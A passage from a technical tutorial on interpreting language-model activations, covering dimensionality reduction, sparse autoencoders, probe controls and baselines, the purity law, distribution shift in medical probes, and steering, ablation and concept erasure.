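t-SNE and UMAP draw nonlinear maps of activations, usually in two dimensions. t-SNE turns the distances from each text to the others into neighbour weights, and adjusts the scale so that every text has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the map until their neighbour weights match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart.

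t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but they distort distances. A tight cluster and a loose one can look the same size on the map, and a wide gap doesn't necessarily mean that the activations are far apart. If the number of neighbours is set low, a continuous cloud can break into clumps, and a different random start can rearrange them. The map's axes don't correspond to directions in activation space, so researchers can't take a direction from the map and add it to a model's activations.

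Variance still matters because both methods usually find neighbours from distances in the full activation space. In the example, frightening and calm texts lie about 2 units apart on the fear coordinate. If the other two coordinates are normally distributed and there are 100 texts, a text near the centre has only about four others within 2 units on those coordinates, two from each class. Its ten nearest neighbours therefore include both frightening and calm texts. With 10,000 texts, about 400 are within that range, and nearly all of the text's closest neighbours belong to its own class. A map can then locally separate frightening and calm texts that PCA would mix.

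Lampinen and colleagues found that t-SNE revealed the hard feature somewhat better than PCA when there was only one easy feature. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one became difficult to find, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters. A map that separates texts by topic but not by fear is therefore weak evidence that fear is missing from the activations.

### Why sparse autoencoders share the bias

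With ĥ for the activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds from its active features, and zᵢ ≥ 0 for the strength of feature i, a common training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term gives more weight to directions with more variance. In the three-coordinate example, ignoring fear adds 1.04 to the average squared error, about as much as leaving 1% of the first coordinate's variance unexplained. An SAE with a limited number of features may therefore reduce its error more by refining its features for topic than by adding one for fear. Lampinen and colleagues pointed out this bias in 2024 as an implication of their results.

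The sparsity penalty can remove weak features entirely. For a feature that is perpendicular to the others and has a true strength a, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept that adds 2 along a single direction is recovered with a strength of 1. If the same concept is spread equally over 16 perpendicular directions, it adds 2/√16 = 0.5 along each, and all 16 are set to zero. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a related result for reasoning. The decoder keeps a simple cue such as the word "wait", but the part it recovers of a signal spread over many dimensions shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The proof assumes an idealised sparse decoder and does not cover the training of a real SAE.

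An SAE's score for explained variance can conceal such losses. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. When an SAE rebuilds the first component almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the rest is approximately

unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

where w is the first component's share of the variance. In Qwen this multiplies the reported error by about 890. Many released SAEs were trained on normalised activations, which can make the problem much smaller.

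A high explained-variance score may have little to do with the concept under study. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a sparse autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in activations at one position in a task that involved completing sentences with the right name. The 15 features that carried information about the names explained only 30.7% of the variance.

### AxBench and its successors

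Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the automatically generated labels of SAE features and had GPT-4o-mini write texts for them, with 144 training examples per concept. The test texts included hard negatives that used related words in a different sense. For steering, another language model rated the outputs for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. These are the averages over the four layers:

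| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA does worst at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues computed the first principal component only from texts that contained the concept, after subtracting the average of their activations. The subtraction removes what these texts have in common, so the component shows how they differ. But including texts without the concept made no significant difference, probably because the concept was rarely the strongest source of variation in either set.

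Using labelled texts to choose the SAE feature for a concept, instead of relying on the features' existing labels, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs therefore usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, and much of the poor result came from unreliable labels. The variance bias can't explain that part. Word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.914, so most of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. This makes the benchmark a weak test of whether a method can find a faint concept that depends on context.

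Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels by matching SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting. They did not test detection, and they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, choosing the steering strength separately for each. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for any given concept.

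MAxBench tests concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and years, rather than yes-or-no concepts. It compares how well ten methods steer four models on six concepts. Appapogu and colleagues found no method that consistently beat prompting. Subspaces with several directions worked more reliably than single directions, provided that they did not have to pass through the origin. Most of the benefit came from the offset, the average activation on texts with the concept, and the choice of directions mattered less. A PCA subspace may therefore steer well more because of the average activation than because of its principal components.

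### Removing the components of neutral text

Some researchers use PCA in the opposite way, to discard the components with the most variance. They compute the main components of neutral texts and remove them from an emotion vector, or from a sentiment vector as one study of Qwen did. With the first k components as the columns of V, the cleaned vector is

δ(clean) = δ − VVᵀδ

Vᵀδ measures how far the vector δ extends along each of the k components, and multiplying by V turns these k numbers back into a vector to subtract. The reasoning is that neutral texts vary in things like topic and format but not in emotion.

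The gain can be large when texts are scarce. In the three-coordinate example with 100 texts per class, the first two entries of the mean difference should be 0, but their estimates have standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.7. A typical estimate might be (1.4, 0.7, 2), which has an AUC of only 0.58 as a probe because the 1.4 multiplies a coordinate with a variance of 100. Neutral texts vary mainly along the first two coordinates, so removing their top two components from the estimate leaves (0, 0, 2), which has an AUC of almost 1. LDA would have much the same effect, but it reduces the influence of noisy directions instead of deleting them as cleaning does, since here it divides each entry by the variance within the classes.

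In a related test on SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed the first component of activations on Wikipedia text before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The reconstruction of everything outside the first component improved by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Delisle and Tan lost none of the component's information because they restored it, whereas researchers who clean a concept vector normally don't restore what they remove.

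Removing the top components of neutral texts from an emotion vector can remove part of the emotion too, because neutral texts may vary in ways that matter for emotion. A match report is livelier than a tax form, for example. Suppose the first coordinate tracked liveliness, and the vectors for terror and unease were (6, 0, 4) and (1, 0, 4). Removing the first coordinate turns both into (0, 0, 4), so the difference between terror and unease is lost. In general, if a share s of the vector's squared length lies along the removed components, the cleaned vector has √(1 − s) of the original length. When Lampinen and colleagues dropped the top components from their networks, the hard features survived better than the easy ones, which suggests that cleaning is safer for a concept the model represents faintly than for one it represents strongly.

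Researchers can't tell whether the cleaning helped from how much length the vector lost. The 38% of squared length removed from the noisy estimate above was all error, while the 69% removed from the terror vector was all part of the concept. To distinguish these cases, researchers can project new labelled texts onto the removed components alone. If the class averages clearly differ there, the cleaning removed either part of the concept or a confound, and texts matched on the suspected confound can help to decide which.

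### Checks for a lost concept

The same test works for ordinary dimensionality reduction. Researchers can fit one probe to the full activations, another to the components they kept and a third to the components they discarded, using the same training and test texts for all three. In the three-coordinate example, the AUCs would be almost 1, 0.5 and almost 1. Researchers should compute the components from the training texts only, and rescale each component to a variance of 1 before fitting a probe with a penalty on large weights. Without rescaling, a signal one-twentieth the size needs a weight 20 times as large to have the same effect on the probe's output, which makes a squared penalty 400 times as large.

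Plotting the probe's score against the number of components also helps. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (Harley, Stinis and colleagues, 2023) does this for a ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight blocks. In the early blocks, a linear classifier kept improving as components were added, up to the full activations, so the low-variance components held useful information. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for 90% of the best accuracy, although they held only 20 to 40% of the variance. A fixed rule such as keeping 90% of the variance would have kept far more components than necessary in those blocks.

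For a mean-difference direction δ, researchers can directly compute the share of its squared length that the kept components retain:

‖Vᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

This share is 0 for the true fear direction in the example, even though those components keep 99.2% of the variance. With few texts, noise in δ can raise it, so a high value is less informative than a low one.

For an SAE, the discarded part is the reconstruction error h − ĥ. If a probe can predict fear from this error on new texts, the SAE has missed some of the information about fear. Researchers can also run the language model with ĥ in place of h and measure its performance on a task that depends on the concept. Average perplexity on ordinary text might barely change even if the model could no longer tell frightening texts from calm ones, because few tokens depend on that difference.

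## Checking what a probe's score shows

A probe's score depends on the probe and the texts as well as on the language model. A probe that detects fear with an AUC of 0.95 may have learned the task on its own instead of finding the model's representation of fear, or it may rely on vocabulary that a simple word count would also detect. An AUC of 0.55 may mean that the model doesn't represent fear, or that the researchers had too few frightening texts to find the representation. Several checks help distinguish these explanations, but only interventions can show whether the model uses the concept.

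### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang argued that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the information in the activations. To measure that ability, they trained the probe on a second task with random labels, which they called a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one for part-of-speech tagging. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use that tag wherever the word appears, so "walk" might be an adjective in every sentence. The probe can tag new sentences correctly only if it has memorised each word's tag. If researchers drew a new random tag for every occurrence, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and the task could not measure memorisation.

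Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe that scores 96% on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 26 points. An MLP probe that scores 97% and 92% has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that in part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were similarly about as accurate as MLP probes but more selective. MLP probes were more accurate at predicting which words depend on each other grammatically. Redesigning the MLP probes made them more selective and only slightly less accurate, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise them, often didn't improve selectivity.

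A concept such as fear applies to a whole text, so the control needs some other property that many texts share. Researchers could give each topic a random label, such as "positive" for hospitals and "negative" for beaches, and measure how well the probe learns these labels. A grouped split already rules out this kind of memorisation, because the probe never sees the test topics in training.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions in a text. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.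 All 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity against the second control, so they detected more than position. Their selectivity averaged 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Selectivity can mislead when the activations make the control task easy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a language model prompted to act as a probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a probe can predict the tag by identifying the word, and activations usually identify the word well. High control accuracy may therefore reflect information in the activations as well as the probe's ability to learn the task.

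Abdelwahab and colleagues limited the ambition probe's capacity by projecting activations onto a few principal components of their template texts before fitting it. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 74% with 20 weights, 78% with 40 and 91% with all 4,096. A probe with 40 weights has little room to memorise thousands of texts, so most of the 78% probably reflects a real regularity. The 13-point gain from 40 weights to 4,096 could come from the extra capacity or from directions that the projection discarded.

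### Description length and the information objection

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needed far more training texts. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure this effort in bits. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the method with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs

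−log₂ p

bits. That is 1 bit for a guess at 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 3.3 bits for a confident mistake at 0.1.

Bob needs the probe too, but with the online code Alice doesn't have to send it. She sends the first block of labels at one bit each. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block. The table gives an invented example with 800 texts and two layers of a model.

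| Texts | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 350 bits | 450 bits |

The probes predict the last block equally well, but the probe on layer A learns the concept from fewer examples, so layer A's description is shorter. Sending the labels without a probe takes 800 bits. Shuffled labels would take at least that many on average, because no probe can predict them.

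*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the alternative, the variational code. This code adds a penalty to the length of the encoded labels. The penalty grows as the distribution over the probe's weights moves away from a prior distribution chosen in advance, so complicated probes produce longer codes. Voita and Titov report that description length gave more stable and informative results than standard probes did.

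Description length also answers an objection that Pimentel and colleagues raised in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Because a model's layers can't add information about the text x, its activations h hold no more information about a label y than x does:

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If no two texts produce the same activations, the two sides are equal. A perfect probe would then score the same on every layer as on the raw text, so its score would reflect only the text.

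Researchers usually reply that they want to know how easily they can extract a concept. Layers A and B may hold the same information about fear, yet their description lengths may differ by 100 bits. The reply is sound, but the result then depends on the kind of probe, since a kernel probe might need a shorter description for layer B. A short description therefore shows only that a given type of probe learns to detect fear from few examples.

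### Baselines for a high score

A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs, so its score estimates how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. The test-awareness probe that *PRISM* rechecked did slightly worse than such a classifier. Even the length of a text can help predict the label. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. The language model that rewrote their texts tended to make correct answers longer, and a classifier that used only the total number of words reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77.

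Shuffling the training labels can reveal errors in the procedure, but it can't rule out confounds. When Abdelwahab and colleagues randomised either the labels or the input tokens in training, accuracy on the original test set fell to around 50%, and they concluded that the probes do not learn the concepts by themselves. But a probe that only counts the word "success" would also fall to 50% with shuffled labels. The check also can't detect whether a probe recognises where an activation came from. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, caution about this for near-perfect probes whose training and test folds contained activations from the same fine-tuned models.

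Shuffled labels are more useful for measuring how much picking the best layer raises a score by chance. In the medical study, probes with shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer for each model and style of text, the average was about 0.56 and the maximum was 0.62. A best-layer AUC of 0.60 on this data could therefore be due to chance, even though it is well above 0.5.

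For continuous labels, such as ratings of arousal, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels ten times, averages the resulting errors, and computes

error reduction = 1 − probe error / average error with shuffled labels

If the probe's error is 0.6 and the shuffled average is 1.5, the probe removes 60% of the error.

Training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score could come from the architecture and the tokens alone. Random weights still give different words different activations, and attention still mixes them, so a probe can often identify which words are in the text. If a fear probe scored 0.90 on the trained model and 0.85 on the untrained one, the model's training would account for only a small part of the score. The gap between the trained and untrained models was large for Othello-GPT.

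Researchers can check whether the two sets of texts differ along almost any direction by scoring 1,000 random directions, using whichever sign works better for each, and seeing where the concept direction's score falls among theirs. In a model with massive activations, most random directions give some weight to the few enormous coordinates. If those coordinates happen to vary with the label, many random directions will separate the classes. A trained probe should easily beat random directions, because they use the labels only to choose a sign.

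Comparing the probe with the model's own answer is also useful. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was correct and compared the probe with the probability the model gave to "Yes". The probe's AUC was higher by 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the two AUCs were within 0.01 of each other, so the probe added little information beyond the model's output.

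Testing many concepts at many layers produces some high scores by chance. Testing 20 concepts at 32 layers takes 640 tests, and a 5% false-positive rate would give about 32 false detections if none of the concepts were present. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 640, which raises the threshold for a detection from 1.6 to about 3.8 standard deviations above chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of detections that are false.

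These corrections fail if the individual tests are too lenient. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran a complete probing procedure on noise. Treating five cross-validation splits of the same texts as independent samples raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to between 22 and 37%. Even without that mistake, chance scores varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the textbook formula predicts, because cross-validation folds share training texts. At least one noise result looked significant in 83 to 95% of sets of 24 tests. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4 and applying the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 3% or less.

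### When few texts carry the signal

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Suppose researchers label passages by their source, with horror novels in one class and comic novels in the other. Only some passages from a horror novel are frightening, and only some from a comic novel are funny. The rest are plain description that could come from either. Hai and Li worked out the best score that any probe can reach here. They call the share of passages that carry the signal, in this case the frightening or funny ones, the purity, α.

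The separation s is the distance between the average frightening and the average funny activation, measured in standard deviations along the LDA direction:

s² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The average plain passage is assumed to lie halfway between them. AUC is the chance that a random horror passage scores above a random comic one, and there are three cases. With α = 0.3 and s = 3 they are:

| Passages that carry the signal | Probability | Average gap | Chance of the right order |
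|---|---|---|---|
| Both | α² = 0.09 | s | Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983 |
| Exactly one | 2α(1 − α) = 0.42 | s/2 | Φ(3/(2√2)) ≈ 0.856 |
| Neither | (1 − α)² = 0.49 | 0 | 0.5 |

Weighting the chances by their probabilities gives Hai and Li's purity law:

best AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

In the example, the best AUC is 0.088 + 0.359 + 0.245, or about 0.69. It would be 0.98 if every passage carried the signal, but only 0.755 if the separation were infinite and 30% of passages carried the signal.

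An AUC of 0.69 could come from a strong signal in 30% of the passages, or from a weak one, with s around 0.7, in all of them. To tell these apart, researchers have to estimate α, the share of passages that carry the signal, for example by reading a sample of them.

The purity law limits nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. Under its assumptions, the odds that a passage comes from a horror novel rise steadily with its LDA score, so no other function of the activation can rank the passages better. For example, an MLP can't detect fear in a horror-novel passage that contains none.

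### The curvature ceiling

Hai and Li also derive a limit that, in theory, applies only to linear probes. Suppose that the activations lie close to a sphere. Its curvature κ is large when the sphere is small, since the radius is 1/√κ. Two classes can be a distance r apart along the surface, but a linear probe depends on the straight line between them, which has length

(2/√κ) sin(√κ r / 2)

This can't exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ. With σ for the standard deviation of the noise along that line, the best linear AUC is at most about

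Φ(√2 / (√κ σ))

The ceiling is 0.92 for a sphere of radius 1 with σ = 1, however far apart the classes are along the surface. For a sphere of half that radius, it is 0.76.

Hai and Li's abstract describes this ceiling as specific to linear probes, but their experiment doesn't support using a nonlinear probe to get past it. They simulated classes on spheres, with noise in every direction. Kernel and MLP probes did no better than linear ones, and even a detector given the true sphere scored 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe. If the noise instead moves activations only along the surface, their formula gives the linear probe at least the AUC it would have on a flat surface, so a nonlinear probe has little to recover there either.

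### Underpowered or absent

A low score is evidence that a concept is absent only if the test would probably have detected it. When scores are unrelated to labels, AUC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of held-out texts in the two classes. For 50 texts of each class, σ₀ is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058. A test with a 5% false-positive rate then requires a measured AUC of

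0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 ≈ 0.595

To pass that mark in 80% of samples, a probe needs a true AUC of about

0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.058 ≈ 0.644

With s = 3, the purity law reaches 0.644 when 22% of the texts carry the signal. The shortcut formula in Hai and Li's abstract gives 17%, because it assumes a weak signal.

If only 10% of the 100 passages carried the signal, the best AUC would be 0.569. Even the ideal probe would then fail the test about two times in three, although the model separates frightening from funny passages by three standard deviations. The test would be underpowered, because detecting the signal 80% of the time would take about 435 held-out texts.

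These figures are optimistic because they assume researchers already know the best direction. In simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the purity the formula predicted. If researchers pool cross-validated scores instead of using one held-out set, Hai and Li's factor of 1.4 alone raises the threshold in the example from 22% to about 32%.

Researchers who report that a concept is absent should also report how large a signal their test could have missed. Suppose the probe scores exactly 0.50 on 1,000 held-out texts that each clearly express either fear or amusement. The standard deviation is now 0.018, so this probe's true AUC is unlikely to be above about 0.53. If the probe found the best direction, s is at most about 0.1. That limit on s does not hold if the probe had too few training texts to find the direction. Researchers can check this by running the same procedure, with the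 same number of texts, on a concept they know the model represents. The same questions apply to the failed search for a persistent emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How well the purity law predicted six models

Hai and Li tested the law on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. For gender, race, religion and age, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic term, such as "man" and "woman". They also wrote matching neutral sentences about a "person". When the data contained only sentences with demographic terms, every probe had an AUC of 1.000. They then estimated s from those sentences and predicted the AUC at nine levels of purity, with 300 sentences at each level.

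The 24 predicted curves had a median error of 0.015. The largest error was 0.048, for gender in BERT. At a purity of 0.3, the law predicted a maximum of about 0.755, and the probes reached 0.67 to 0.73. This agrees with the theory, since a probe trained on few texts should fall short of the maximum.

The test is less demanding than the small errors suggest. The estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, and above 6.6 the law is almost independent of s. All the predicted curves are therefore nearly the same:

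0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

Hai and Li also gave the neutral sentences random labels, which guaranteed that they would dilute the score. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of dilution on real activations, but it provides little evidence about the separations of 1 to 3 where s would matter. The one informative case is gender in Qwen, where the separation fell to 2.8 when a language model paraphrased the sentences. The law then predicted an AUC of 0.977, and the probe reached 0.984.

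The law also assumes that both classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance, and that neutral texts carry no information about the label. Hai and Li found that the last assumption fails for ordinary text. A gender probe trained on marked sentences distinguished neutral sentences about male-dominated professions from those about female-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. When they made 75% of the neutral labels follow the stereotype, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 at low purity instead of falling towards 0.5. Plain description may likewise be gloomier in a horror novel than in a comic one, and a probe could detect the difference.

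Nonlinear probes did not help in these models either. With 300 sentences, the median AUC was 0.068 lower for a kernel probe than for the linear one, and 0.015 lower for an MLP. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four of 72 comparisons.

### New kinds of text

A probe can pass all of these checks on one collection of texts and fail on another. Mishra and colleagues tried to find out which changes do the damage. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four styles, or registers: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained logistic probes on textbook versions of 400 questions, using activations from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on other questions. These are the average AUCs:

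| Test texts | AUC |
|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | 0.78 |
| MedQA, patient style | 0.73 |
| MedQA, colloquial style | 0.70 |
| MedQA, clinical notes | 0.63 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, only the questions rewritten in MedQA style | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, questions and answers rewritten by Claude | 0.73 |

Probe performance fell least on new medical specialties, by an average of 0.031 when probes trained on seven specialties were tested on eight others. It fell by 0.095 when the register changed, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the direction for correct answers is largely stable across registers but does not hold between some corpora.

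That ranking depends partly on how they chose the layers. For each register they used the layer that did best on it, but for the new corpora they kept the layer that did best on textbook questions. When they used the textbook layer for the registers too, the average drop rose from 0.095 to 0.160, which is more than the drop on MMLU-medical. A monitor has to use a layer chosen in advance, so 0.160 is the more realistic figure.

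The probe's score may also have dropped so much on MedMCQA because the probe relied partly on answer length. It was trained on rewritten answers, whose length partly predicted the label, but counting words scored only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since rewriting only the questions changed nothing, while rewriting the answers too restored most of the score. It is also simpler than the explanation Mishra and colleagues reach by elimination, that the drop comes from how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers. They argue that length can't affect their comparisons because the same procedure produced all the inputs, but that procedure didn't produce the original MedMCQA answers.

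Answer length doesn't fully explain the probes' scores. Probes trained and tested on the original MedQA answers had an average AUC of 0.653, while counting words scored 0.52. On 84 questions that patients posted online, with correct and incorrect answers matched in length, the textbook probe scored 0.70 on Qwen and 0.68 on Llama, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the two Gemma models. Training on original MedQA answers and testing on original MedMCQA answers would show how much of the drop remains without the length cue.

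The type of probe made less difference than the type of text. Mean-difference probes lost 0.075 across registers, compared with 0.095 for logistic probes. They did slightly worse than logistic probes on textbook questions but better on clinical notes in all four models, by 0.070 on average. This fits the general advantage of mean-difference probes when the noise in new texts differs from that in the training texts. MLP probes outperformed logistic ones by 0.037 on average. Mishra and colleagues dismiss this gain because the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 cases, but both probes scored the same questions, so a paired comparison could have detected a smaller difference.

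AUC also doesn't show whether the best cut-off changes between registers, because it only measures ranking. For Llama, the best cut-off on the probe's output was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patient questions and 0.04 for colloquial ones. A monitor with a fixed cut-off would therefore make many errors after a change of register, even if its AUC barely changed. The probe also rejected some correct answers that contained a negation. For example, it gave a probability of 0.000 to the correct statement that bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. Training on more registers raised the AUC on the three other registers by 0.061 on average, and Mishra and colleagues suggest also balancing affirmative and negative statements in the training data.

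## Testing whether the model uses the concept

To find out whether a language model uses a concept that a probe can read, researchers change the concept's representation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. They can add a direction to the activations, remove one, or replace part of an activation with the corresponding part from another text. All three can change the output for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the results mean little without controls.

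### Steering, ablation and erasure

Steering adds a direction v to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can add a concept's direction to the activations at one layer, or subtract it, and let the model compute the remaining layers as usual. They choose the layer, the tokens to edit and the strength α of the edit. Anthropic tested the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. If adding a fear direction makes the output more fearful and subtracting it makes the output calmer, the later layers respond to that direction. But this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes.

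Directional ablation removes a direction. If v has length 1,

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Every activation then scores zero along v, so later layers can't use differences along it. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, researchers put them in the columns of a matrix Q and compute

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

where β is the fraction to remove, from 0 to 1. If the model then does worse on a task that involves fear, it was probably using something along those directions.

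Removing a probe's direction doesn't always remove the concept. In the earlier two-number example, frightening texts average (2, 0), calm texts average (0, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The LDA direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.78, −0.62). Ablating it leaves the class averages at (0.78, 0.98) and (0, 0), and a new linear probe still reaches an AUC of about 0.75. Ablating the mean-difference direction (1, 0) instead makes the averages equal and lowers the AUC to 0.5.

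LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a yes-or-no concept with mean difference δ, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − δ × [w · (h − μ)] / (w · δ)

where μ is the average of all activations and w is the LDA direction. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the LDA weights and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the example, it turns (h₁, h₂) into (1 + 0.8h₂, h₂), which replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction from the second. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to its average and 3 for setting it to zero.

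When the averages are equal, no linear readout can beat a constant guess on expected loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the AUC can still differ from 0.5, because it measures ranking. Suppose that every calm text scores 0, three quarters of the frightening texts score −1 and the rest score 3. Both averages are 0, but a random frightening text scores below a random calm one three quarters of the time.

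Nonlinear information can also remain after erasure. In the exclusive-or pattern the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. EleutherAI warns that a LEACE variant using each text's true label can even increase nonlinearly readable information. Attention can also bring the concept back from unedited tokens, which is one reason to erase it at every layer.

### Amnesic probing

The "remove it and see" test became established with Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from the vectors that BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses to predict words, and measured how much accuracy it lost. LEACE did not exist yet, so they used an iterative method:

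1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.

They compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before they removed any directions.

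| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
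| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The broad part of speech matters for word prediction, since removing it lowered accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions did. For grammatical relations, the method removed nearly the whole vector, so removing random directions did almost as much damage. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them didn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers.

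In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase ends may therefore matter slightly for the task BERT was trained on.

A second control checked whether the method had removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

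Barez and colleagues point out that amnesic probing assumes the property is decodable and the erasure removes it cleanly. They contrast amnesic probing with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and tests whether the copied information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Controls for an intervention

Almost any edit disturbs the model a little, so researchers need to know how much of the effect is specific to the concept. They usually compare the edit with the same edit made using random directions. The random directions have the same length as the concept direction when steering, and researchers remove the same number of them as concept directions (equal rank) when ablating.

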